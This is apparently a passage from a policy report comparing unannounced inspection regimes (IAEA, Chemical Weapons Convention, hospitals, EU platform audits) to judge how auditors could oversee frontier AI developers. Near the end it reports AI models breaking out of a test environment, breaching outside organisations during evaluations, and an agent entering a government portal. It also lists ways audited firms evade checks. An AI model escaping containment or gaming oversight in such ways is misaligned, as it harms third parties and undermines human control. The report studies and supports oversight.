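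Five years is a long interval between visits if the auditor can see only what happens in the week of the visit. In the earlier example of a developer facing a $26 million fine, one random visit every five years would reduce the expected fine to $0.1 million a week, too little to deter even the $0.3 million shortcut. Testing products and reading purchase records partly solves this problem, because both can reveal what happened in earlier weeks.

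The 2013 recommendation tells notified bodies to secure access by contract. If auditors need a visa, the manufacturer should sign an open invitation in advance, and the notified body fills in the date later. The manufacturer must also say when it will not be producing the device, so that auditors don't visit at those times. Access extends to critical subcontractors and crucial suppliers. The contract should let the notified body withdraw as soon as it can no longer count on unannounced access.

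An auditor of AI developers could copy most of these terms. Instead of providing a visa invitation, the developer could issue security badges and sign confidentiality agreements at the start of the year. The access clause might also cover the outside companies that run its computing centres or test its models. The threat to withdraw is the weak point, because a notified body that withdraws loses a paying client, and the trial in Gujarat gives reason to think that this may influence auditors. The threat would be stronger if the auditor had to report a refused visit to a regulator immediately.

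It is unclear how much the new visits have achieved. The PIP case shows that a determined company can deceive an auditor who always gives notice, but one fraud can't show how common such deception was or how much of it surprise visits have since prevented.

### Hospitals that must always be ready

The Joint Commission introduced unannounced surveys for hospital accreditation in 2006, a change that no single scandal explains. Scanlan and colleagues report that the Commission's aim was good care at all times and that it justified the change as the "right thing to do". That is a reasonable argument of principle, but it gives later studies no prediction to check. The fall in patient deaths during survey weeks doesn't show whether hospitals were safer between surveys after 2006 than before.

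Australia moved more gradually, running a trial in 2017 and making short-notice assessments compulsory for all public and private hospitals in July 2023. Hospitals in the trial argued that these assessments gave a more accurate picture and made safety part of daily work. Supporters also expected them to save money, because hospitals had been spending heavily to prepare for scheduled assessments.

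Another reason was gaming. Scanlan and colleagues list several tactics, including putting the most compliant staff on duty during the visit, planning the timetable so that assessors miss weak areas, distracting assessors, and building friendly relationships with them that might soften their judgement. Short notice should make the first two harder but does little about the other two, which happen after the assessors arrive. A manager with 48 hours' notice, Scanlan and colleagues' example of a short-notice period, can still swap some shifts but has no time to retrain a ward's staff.

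Scanlan's team is studying one public health service in Queensland, with a 331-bed regional hospital and a 36-bed rural hospital. The researchers will compare safety indicators, such as deaths and hospital-acquired infections, from the 12 months before the first short-notice assessment with those from the six months after it. They will also survey staff before and after the assessment, and interview them afterwards.

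The study should show how staff experience the new system, but the effect of surprise will be hard to isolate. There are no comparison hospitals, so a bad flu season or a change in funding could look like an effect of the assessment. Hospitals may also have raised their standards during the 12-month baseline if they already knew that assessors could come at short notice. A before-and-after comparison would then miss much of the deterrence and measure mainly what happens after a visit. Comparing the last years of the old system with the first years of the new one, across many hospitals, would come closer to measuring the effect of surprise.

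### Cost, absent staff and disruption

Critics of surprise visits often warn that the people inspectors need won't be there. If the employer's representative has to come from elsewhere, an OSHA inspector will wait, but should normally start within an hour. If an inspection depends on a particular person, the OSHA office can use one of the exceptions to give up to a day's notice. FDA likewise announces some domestic inspections to make sure records and staff are available, but it doesn't let the company negotiate the day or time. In the Danish hospital trial, absent staff were not a problem.

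A frontier AI developer could lie somewhere between a hospital and a small workshop. Someone is usually on call for its running systems, but perhaps only two people understand how it tested its latest model for hacking ability. An auditor could copy the logs on arrival and interview those two people the next week. The delay would give them time to agree on a story, though not to change the copied logs. (OSHA's inspectors have the legal right to question employees in private, and they can treat a refusal to allow this as a refusal of the inspection.)

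The cost of a failed unannounced visit depends heavily on distance. An OSHA inspector who finds a workshop closed can come back the next day, but an FDA investigator who flies to India and finds a plant idle has wasted a long trip. FDA planned to use staff based in India and China for its second pilot, which makes a failed visit cheaper, but those offices have been hard to staff. In November 2021, five of their 15 posts for drug investigators were vacant. Under the European recommendation, the manufacturer's contract should require it to pay for the visit and any device testing. Most frontier AI developers have their main offices in a few cities, so an auditor with staff nearby would have less trouble with travel than FDA does.

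These regimes have only partly addressed the objection that surprise inspections disrupt work, and have answered it less fully than other objections. OSHA inspectors normally come during working hours, follow the site's own safety rules and must avoid disrupting work unreasonably. But a surprise visit still takes managers away from planned work, and nobody seems to have compared this disruption with the weeks of preparation that an announced audit can take. The Australian argument about preparation suggests that unannounced audits could reduce the total burden, particularly in an organisation that tends to over-prepare.

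Companies can also delay inspectors at the front desk. OSHA tells its inspectors to sign the visitors' book if asked, but never to sign a waiver or release, including an employer's form about trade secrets. An AI developer could easily ask an unannounced auditor to sign a new confidentiality agreement, then say that its lawyer can't discuss it for two days, which would give the company two days' notice of the audit. The contract can prevent this by listing every document an auditor must sign.

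## Inspections of secret or security-sensitive sites

Frontier AI developers have good reasons to be careful about visitors. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run the model without its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and records of testing a model for biological weapons knowledge may contain dangerous answers. Developers can therefore object that an unannounced audit may expose information no outsider should see.

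But a dishonest auditor could steal the weights on an announced date too. Notice protects secrets mainly by giving the host time to check who is coming, put papers away and decide which rooms to open. If the host can do most of this before it knows the date, surprise adds little risk. Inspectors of nuclear plants and chemical factories have faced the same problem, and the rules they work under show how much a host can settle in advance. (The rules can't show how often secrets leaked anyway.)

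### Checking nuclear material at short notice

Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a plant's reports with its records and measure the material themselves. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the standard agreement requires the agency to give at least a week's notice, or at least 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

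Factories that make reactor fuel have short-notice inspections on random dates. These rely on a "mailbox", to which the operator sends its operating data almost as events happen, before it knows whether anyone will check them. When inspectors arrive, they compare the data with what is in the factory, and the operator can no longer change what it declared.

Suppose inspectors visit a fuel factory on six random days out of 250 working days a year, each batch of fuel stays there for five days, and inspectors always spot a false declaration if the batch is still there. They have about a 12% chance of catching one false declaration. If the operator lies about 20 batches at different times of the year, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 96%. Random inspections are therefore much more likely to detect repeated false declarations than a single one.

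An AI developer could use a mailbox, a store of dated records held by an outside body, without revealing its logs. Each day it would send the mailbox a digital fingerprint of that day's logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. An auditor who arrived months later could check the logs against the fingerprints to see whether they had changed, but this check wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start.

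At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, inspectors need to see the hall where the machines stand, since the operator could be enriching uranium there beyond the declared level. But the centrifuges' design is sensitive because it could help another country make material for a bomb. For plants with a declared level of 5% or less, an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access lets inspectors into the hall at short notice. They can look around, measure radiation, take samples and attach seals. What they do, and how often, depends on the plant's design. The arrangement protects the centrifuges' design by limiting what inspectors do in the hall, so the operator doesn't need weeks of warning.

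### Visits to places a country has not declared

Routine IAEA inspections cover nuclear material that countries have declared. Powell, then US Secretary of State, wrote in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the world learned the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only at the end of the Gulf War. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that adopt it. Inspectors can use a visit under the protocol, called complementary access, to make sure that a site holds no undeclared material, for example, or to resolve an inconsistency in what the country has reported.

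The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice of complementary access. If its inspectors are already inspecting a site, it needs to give only two hours' notice to visit another place there. It may give even less in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and the planned activities, so the country learns the scope but has little time to act on it.

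The two-hour rule would suit AI audits. An auditor in the building for an announced audit has already passed security and signed the agreements, so they could ask to see a different team's records within two hours. This would add some surprise to an audit whose date the developer has known for months.

Complementary access is fairly rare. In one reporting period, as pandemic restrictions eased, the IAEA made 140 such visits, compared with 2,262 inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The number is low partly because the protocol forbids the agency from checking a country's declarations mechanically or systematically.

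Short notice also makes it easier for an impostor, such as a spy posing as an auditor, to get in, since the host has less time to check the visitor's story. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, an American nuclear site must not admit an IAEA inspector until the NRC has confirmed the person's credentials, and it must phone the NRC promptly if an inspector arrives without notice. An AI developer would need a similar number to call. Whoever answers would have to confirm the auditor's credentials within minutes, because a longer wait would in effect give the developer notice of the audit.

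### How managed access works

Managed access lets inspectors into a sensitive place while the host hides what they don't need to see. In nuclear safeguards, the country requests managed access and then agrees on the arrangements with the IAEA. These can protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone make nuclear weapons, or meet safety and security requirements. But they must still let the IAEA obtain credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

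Some arrangements for managed access can be made long before a visit. A country can tell the IAEA in its declarations which places may need it. In the United States, the *Subsidiary arrangements* provision of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a private site ask the government to negotiate site-specific procedures with the IAEA.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host of a challenge inspection, which investigates a suspected breach, hide things unrelated to chemical weapons. The host first tells the inspectors at a briefing which areas, documents and equipment it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan naming the areas they want to enter, and the two sides negotiate access to each place.

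The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or related substances, so that the results don't reveal a secret recipe. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

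In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to settle the concern another way. It may not use secrecy to conceal a breach.

An auditor might want to know whether an AI developer tested the released version of a model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The developer could hide the questions and answers but show the date, model version, score and sign-off for each test. The auditor would compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the released one, without seeing the weights. A biologist with security clearance could then open 20 test records chosen by the auditor in a secure room, to check that the scores were fair.

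Logging off computers, one of the permitted measures, would ruin an AI audit because nearly all the evidence at an AI developer is on its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still learn a lot from tanks, pipes and soil. The terms of an AI audit would have to say which screens and logs must stay available, whatever else the developer covers.

### From request to entry in a challenge inspection

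A member country that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection from the convention's Executive Council and Director-General. The request includes the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the type of site and the reason for concern. The requesting country can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General can pass it on at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

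The table gives the time limits for a site that the country has not declared.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the point of entry |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits | 36 hours after they arrive |
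| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host that got the minimum notice and used every delay could keep inspectors out for 120 hours after learning the location. The two sides can spend most of that time negotiating the perimeter. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's proposal becomes final. The host must still give access to the area in the original request, though it can negotiate how much the inspectors see. At many sites the country has declared, inspectors must be let in within three hours of reaching the perimeter.

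The inspectors can gather evidence while they wait. From the perimeter they can film the exits, search most of the vehicles that leave, and take samples of air, soil and waste water. To hide chemical weapons production, the host has to move the equipment past the inspectors or clean it well enough to leave no trace. However, vehicles can leave unrecorded at first, because the host doesn't have to record departures until 24 hours after the minimum notice. Inspectors also can't search people or private cars leaving the site.

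A fence would be almost useless in an AI audit, because a developer can delete a log or move a file without sending anything through the gate. The same order of events is still worth following. Once the developer has switched off automatic deletion and the logs are safely copied, the two sides can spend several days negotiating what the auditor may read. The mailbox fingerprints would be a useful backup if the copying started late.

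### A power that nobody has used

No country appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) still called such a request "uncharted territory" two years after an attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma.

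The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations. But deterrence can't fully explain why no government has requested an inspection, because governments have accused one another of breaking the convention and still not asked for one. A request is a public accusation that may damage relations between the two countries. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country had five days to clean up, the request embarrasses the accuser and makes the accused country look innocent.

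The power to request challenge inspections probably weakens the longer it goes unused. A government that has never seen one may conclude that there is almost no chance of one, and any request it made would then seem even more hostile. Inspectors also get no practice with real cases. Some officials and analysts have warned that the power will lose its credibility and any deterrent effect if nobody uses it.

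An AI regulator that kept surprise inspections for serious suspicions could become reluctant to use them, since even a well-founded inspection would make headlines and might affect the developer's share price. The IAEA's random inspections avoid this problem because selecting a site at random doesn't imply wrongdoing. Regular inspections also test the arrangements, so the auditor would discover problems such as security badges that no longer work before an urgent inspection.

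It also seems important that the IAEA can decide on complementary access itself, without waiting for another country to complain. This may help explain why it made 140 such visits while nobody has requested a challenge inspection, even though the political setting is similar. The comparison is rough, because challenge inspections are meant for suspected violations, while complementary access often has a more routine purpose.

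### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at nuclear sites in 1978. They work at a plant full time, so the staff know an inspector may be around but not what the inspector will look at next. The NRC normally announces visits by larger teams so that it can coordinate with the plant, but it doesn't announce the residents' daily work.

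A nuclear plant must give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once the inspector has shown identification and complied with the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* rule also requires a reactor operator to ensure that its staff and contractors don't tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule at an AI developer, which would have to cover internal chat, would let the security desk check an auditor's badge without alerting the team the auditor wants to see.

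Nuclear plant operators raised the confidentiality objection when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed its rules on inspectors' access. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis, 1979) summarised 26 public comments for the commissioners, eight of which raised concerns about access. One commenter wanted inspectors to have only limited access to operations that involved trade secrets. The NRC's staff rejected this because federal employees are legally required to keep such information confidential and the agency checks inspection reports for trade secrets before publishing them.

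Another commenter argued that the inspections would be illegal searches, like the one in the *Barlow's* case. The staff replied that companies with a nuclear licence had consented to lawful inspections in advance, and that nuclear power fell under the exception for closely regulated industries. The NRC also refused to let companies examine inspectors' personal histories and security investigations, and it vetted the inspectors itself.

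Even with these rules, practical details can give away an unannounced inspection. An NRC guidance page quotes a plant operator that wanted to call in an escort when an inspector arrived outside working hours, and considered the delay minor. The NRC's regional offices were concerned enough that the agency's lawyers issued guidance on the meaning of "immediate unfettered access". Calling in an escort from home also means that one more person knows about the inspection. AI auditors could avoid needing an escort in most areas by completing the developer's security training in advance.

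An inspector who spends years among the same people may start to see problems from the company's point of view, a risk known as capture. To reduce it, the NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. The agency loses some local knowledge with each rotation, because the new inspector has to learn how the plant works.

Rotation would be harder for embedded evaluators in AI. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator's next post might well be at a direct competitor, whose engineers would want to know what the evaluator had just seen. A regulator could require a break of several months between developers, or rotate evaluators into work that involves no developer's secrets, but either option would need a larger staff.

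### What AI auditors could copy

The nuclear and chemical regimes settle most questions about whether inspectors can be trusted before anyone knows the inspection date. The IAEA's board approves each inspector, and the country to be inspected can then object. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors also get multiple-entry visas, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* page. For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a list of specially designated inspectors and bars citizens of either the accusing or the accused country from the team. AI developers could help vet a pool of auditors once a year and object to anyone with ties to a competitor. They shouldn't be able to object when auditors arrive, and the pool should be large enough that its members' travel plans don't reveal the date of an audit.

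An auditor and a developer could also agree in advance on the rooms, the equipment and how to treat each kind of secret. For example, they might decide that an auditor reads dangerous test results only on the developer's own computers, in a room without phones, and never handles the weights. The developer would then know what happens in a surprise audit, but not when it will happen or which records the auditor will pick. But a developer that knows which rooms are off limits could hide things there, so the auditor needs a way to check those rooms too, even if only from the doorway.

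An audit report can leak secrets as well. After a challenge inspection, the inspected country can ask the inspectors to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, and the inspectorate keeps the details of the suspected breach in a protected appendix. A developer's auditor could likewise publish its conclusions and give a regulator the details.

Technology may eventually reduce how much auditors need to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Both sides would see only the result. The board warns that this is unlikely to be secure against every government's spies. Confidential computing also wouldn't help auditors check whether staff read their monitoring alerts.

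The United States had no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards, but in 1967 it offered to put its civil nuclear plants under them. According to Powell, the offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it showed that the costs of safeguards and the risk to trade secrets wouldn't put them at a commercial disadvantage. AI developers may likewise accept surprise audits more readily if their competitors face them too.

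### Where the comparison breaks down

If a nuclear plant's records show 500 kilograms of uranium and inspectors can find only 480, someone has to explain the difference. A similar check wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that computing power is easier to measure because it depends on chips and electricity. An auditor could use such measurements to look for a large training run that the developer hadn't reported, but not to check whether a safety committee met before a release.

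A leak is also more serious because model weights can be copied. An inspector can't carry away an enrichment plant, but a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once the weights leak, nobody can get them back. The confidentiality objection is therefore stronger for AI weights than for nuclear power. It is much weaker for the meeting minutes, sign-offs and alert logs that make up most of a compliance audit, because an auditor can read these without access to the weights.

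The legal basis also differs, because the IAEA inspects countries, and a country can stop cooperating. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then suspended it in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States can exclude any activity from its own Additional Protocol if it decides that access would directly affect national security. A government might similarly keep auditors away from AI work done for its armed forces.

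A company has no right to suspend the law of the country where it operates. If a law provides for surprise audits, a regulator can ask a court to enforce them, with fines if necessary, so domestic law could be stronger than either treaty. Without such a law, auditors can rely only on a contract or the developer's promise, and a developer may be able to withdraw from those more easily than Iran withdrew from its protocol.

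## Paper compliance in document-based audits and at AI developers

Auditors often rely on documents, most of them written by the organisation they are auditing. If a developer's safety framework requires a committee to review the test results before every release, an auditor who wasn't at the meetings has to look for minutes with a date, a list of those present and a decision. But the developer can write such minutes without holding the meetings.

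Suppose the developer made 20 releases last year and the committee met before 12 of them. With a few weeks' notice of an audit, staff can hold the missing reviews late, after customers have started using the models. They can also write minutes now and backdate them, or leave the file alone and choose what to show. If the auditor asks for five examples and the developer picks them, all five will be releases the committee met to review beforehand. If the auditor picks five of the 20 at random, the chance of that is about 5%. To sample at random, the auditor needs a complete list of releases from a source other than the committee's files.

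Unannounced audits make all three tricks harder, but they don't help if the committee meets for five minutes before every release and approves whatever is proposed.

### A safety certificate in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA never visited the factory, and a subcontractor carried out the audits in June and July.

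A Pakistani federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. A wooden mezzanine, built without permission, burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. A man who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came, which would mean that the managers knew the audit dates in advance.

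RINA (2018) replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. It also said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check what the auditors looked at. Neither account is neutral, because Clean Clothes Campaign was pressing for compensation for the families and RINA was defending itself against blame.

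RINA's explanation fits some of the faults better than others. The last two columns of the table are estimates and do not come from the investigation.

| Reported fault | Time needed to hide or change it | Check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinguishers up only for audits | An hour | An unannounced visit |
| Locked exits | Minutes | An unannounced visit |
| No fire alarms | Days | Setting off the alarm, on any visit |
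| Illegal mezzanine | Weeks | Comparing the building with its approved plans |
| Workers told to lie | None, if the threat is permanent | Interviews away from the factory |
| Unregistered workers | Months | Comparing a head count with the social security register |

Police investigators estimated that 1,293 people were in the building when the fire broke out, but the factory had registered only 268 workers with the social security institution. Even on a visit arranged months ahead, an auditor who compared the number of workers on the floor with the number registered would have had good reason to doubt the factory's other papers. So an unannounced visit might have exposed the faults with the locks and the extinguishers, but finding most of the others required a more thorough audit.

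Nobody involved in the certificate accepted responsibility for it. RINA blamed the government for failing to follow up its inspections. Social Accountability International (SAI), which owns the standard, said RINA alone was responsible for decisions at the factory. SAI later banned subcontracting of these audits in Pakistan.

Even if RINA is right, buyers in September had a certificate that described conditions in June and July. Brundage and colleagues expect conclusions about AI systems to go out of date faster, and warn that some may become misleading within days or weeks.

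### Annual audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a large public collection of document-based audits of technology companies. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024.

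The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) gives platforms plenty of notice of an audit. The platform chooses the auditor, and the two agree in writing on the start and end dates and a complete list of the obligations to be checked. Before the auditor begins, the platform must describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor still chooses its own methods and samples, and gets access to data, staff, premises and computer systems.

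Each audit must also cover the whole period since the last one, so announcing the date should do little harm to the audit where the platform keeps complete records. One result in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) fits this well. The obligation that platforms failed most often, with negative opinions in 43% of reports, was to tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. A computer system can record when each reply went out, so an auditor can find the late ones months afterwards.

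Auditors found it much harder to judge whether platforms were managing "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or to political debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. Most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and whether its paperwork linked each risk to a countermeasure. Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had an assessment.

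Some platforms also supplied the definitions that their auditors used. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examines the audit of Facebook by the accounting firm EY. Under the contract, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. The law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, which Facebook defined as at least seven violations in a year. An auditor can carefully check whether a company follows such definitions without asking whether they are good enough.

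Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had tested the platforms extensively, for instance by submitting many complaints and observing what happened. For one requirement, EY reported inspecting "a submission" to Facebook and confirming that an automatic receipt went out. The EU rules require tests only when the auditor has reasonable doubts, but auditors may run more. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

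### What happened after a critical audit

The social media platform X had a different auditor, FTI Consulting, which did more with much the same powers. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions. When X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data, FTI asked for the assessment, and X failed to produce it. FTI also could not verify that X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessments, or had ever created them. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on risk management. (Holznagel notes that X may simply have complied less than the others.)

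X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk management. It replied that the European Commission was already investigating it, that the meaning of the rules was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit.

BDO followed the guidance of an accounting industry group, which advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. The auditors say they do this because the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving these obligations out, and points out that they are often the ones that most need an audit.

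The practice also makes the statistics hard to interpret. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, reports that negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. These percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If 11 of 100 obligations fail and auditors then stop judging six of those 11, five failures remain among 94 obligations, and the rate drops to about 5% though no platform has changed anything. Some platforms certainly did improve, and it is unclear how much of the reported fall came about this way. But X went from several negative opinions to none after changing its auditor and rejecting the risk management advice.

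Changing auditors does not always lead to a more lenient audit. The marketplace AliExpress also changed auditors for the second round, and by the third its auditor was FTI. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low". Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI concluded the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. In the same round, Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the retailer Shein because of open investigations.

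An unannounced visit would have changed little of this. The auditors already had the right to request almost any record, and the weak points were the definitions, the lack of testing and the platform's freedom to choose its next auditor. The Gujarat trial found that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make them report much more honestly. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop AI developers from seeking out favourable auditors.

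### Gaps between promises and practice at AI developers

In October 2024, Anthropic reported several departures from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months, but it finished the latest round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says the extra days made the evaluations better. The company then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

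The other departures were in how staff ran the tests. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a test can understate how dangerous a model is. In another area, the tests weren't designed to establish a safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all the departures posed minimal risk.

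An auditor can tell that a test was three days late by comparing two dates, and advance notice of the audit makes no difference if nobody can alter the log. If a developer has promised a safety report with every new model, anyone can see when the report is late or missing. But it takes an expert to notice that a test left out a standard technique, either by reading the test plan or by repeating the test, and the file would still list the test as complete.

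More recent cases concern what the promise means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified, in the safety report released with the model, that a high cyber rating alone did not trigger the extra safeguards.

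An auditor who had read every log at OpenAI would still have had to decide which interpretation was correct. If the auditor had accepted the company's own, as EY did with Facebook's definitions, OpenAI would have passed. The clarification came out at the same time as the model, so outsiders had no chance to question it before the release.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, critics made a second allegation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought a model in use inside the company had apparently reached "Critical". This is the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk and requires safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. Both were judging from public information,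 and Calvin made his point partly by asking whether OpenAI disputed the rating. An auditor with inside access could have checked what rating OpenAI had given the model, when, and on what evidence.

### Would an audit have found the 2026 breaches sooner?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and it told the government in September.

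A company can't hide a breach it doesn't know about, so making the audit unannounced would not have helped uncover the portal access before August. An announced audit might have done slightly better, if staff had found the problem while searching their logs to prepare.

But an occasional audit would probably have missed both incidents. If an auditor makes one random visit a year on average, the chance of a visit is about 22% in any given three months and about 15% in any two. The auditor would then have to open the right file. If a developer has 10,000 records of evaluation runs, three of which show a breach, and the auditor reads 100 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is about 3%. The chance that the auditor both visits within a given three months and finds a breach is therefore less than 1%.

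An automated search of all the logs would have had a much better chance of finding connections to outside systems, but only if the logs had recorded them and somebody had thought to look for them. A developer could run such a search every day without an auditor.

The delay between discovery and disclosure is easier to audit. If OpenAI recorded the portal access in an incident register in August, an auditor who asked for the register later that month could have seen the entry before the Australian government heard about the access. An unannounced audit might help a little here, because a developer expecting an audit could send its overdue notifications the week before. The dates alone don't show that OpenAI was slow, since a company may need several weeks to establish what happened.

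### Auditing against a framework that changes

A developer can usually amend its own safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite of the earlier policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Four amendments followed, and the last, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. An auditor checking the twelve months to the end of July 2026 would have had to work with six versions.

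The February rewrite removed some promises an auditor might have checked. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, lists among them a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. According to the essay, Anthropic's reason was that keeping this commitment while competitors continued would not make the world safer. The new policy relies more on published goals. An auditor can check whether a company has met a goal, but missing one isn't a breach in the way that breaking a promise is. Some goals consist of producing a document. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. An auditor could quickly confirm that this report exists, but would need much longer to find out whether it led to any improvement.

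Small edits to a developer's own standard can also change the result of an audit. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about the security standard it had set for its more capable models. The standard had excluded only one kind of insider threat, highly sophisticated employees working under pressure from a state, but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an auditor who found that a skilled employee could steal a model would have reported a violation before the change and not after it.

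The simplest protection is to judge each action by the version of the policy in force that day. Suppose a developer evaluates its models every five months, in breach of a three-month rule, and then changes the rule to six months. An auditor who reads only the current policy will find nothing wrong with the earlier tests. Auditors can avoid this mistake if the developer keeps old versions public, as Anthropic does. The developer can still adopt a weaker rule for the future, but the auditor can report what changed and whether the developer was already struggling to comply.

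Advance notice can also give a developer time to amend its rules before an audit, depending on how long its procedures take. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson, responding to criticism of changes to the company's policy, said the policy can't simply be updated at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. Completing these steps would be difficult with 48 hours' notice of an audit but quite possible with three months'.

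Some amendments make a policy easier to audit. Anthropic's policy defined one danger threshold partly by whether AI was doubling the rate of progress in AI, and readers asked whether this meant progress in model capabilities or in researcher productivity. An April 2026 amendment clarified that it meant model capabilities. Another amendment later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, which could make it harder for the company to replace a critical reviewer as X did. A ban on all amendments would have blocked these changes too.

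### Gaps that leave no report

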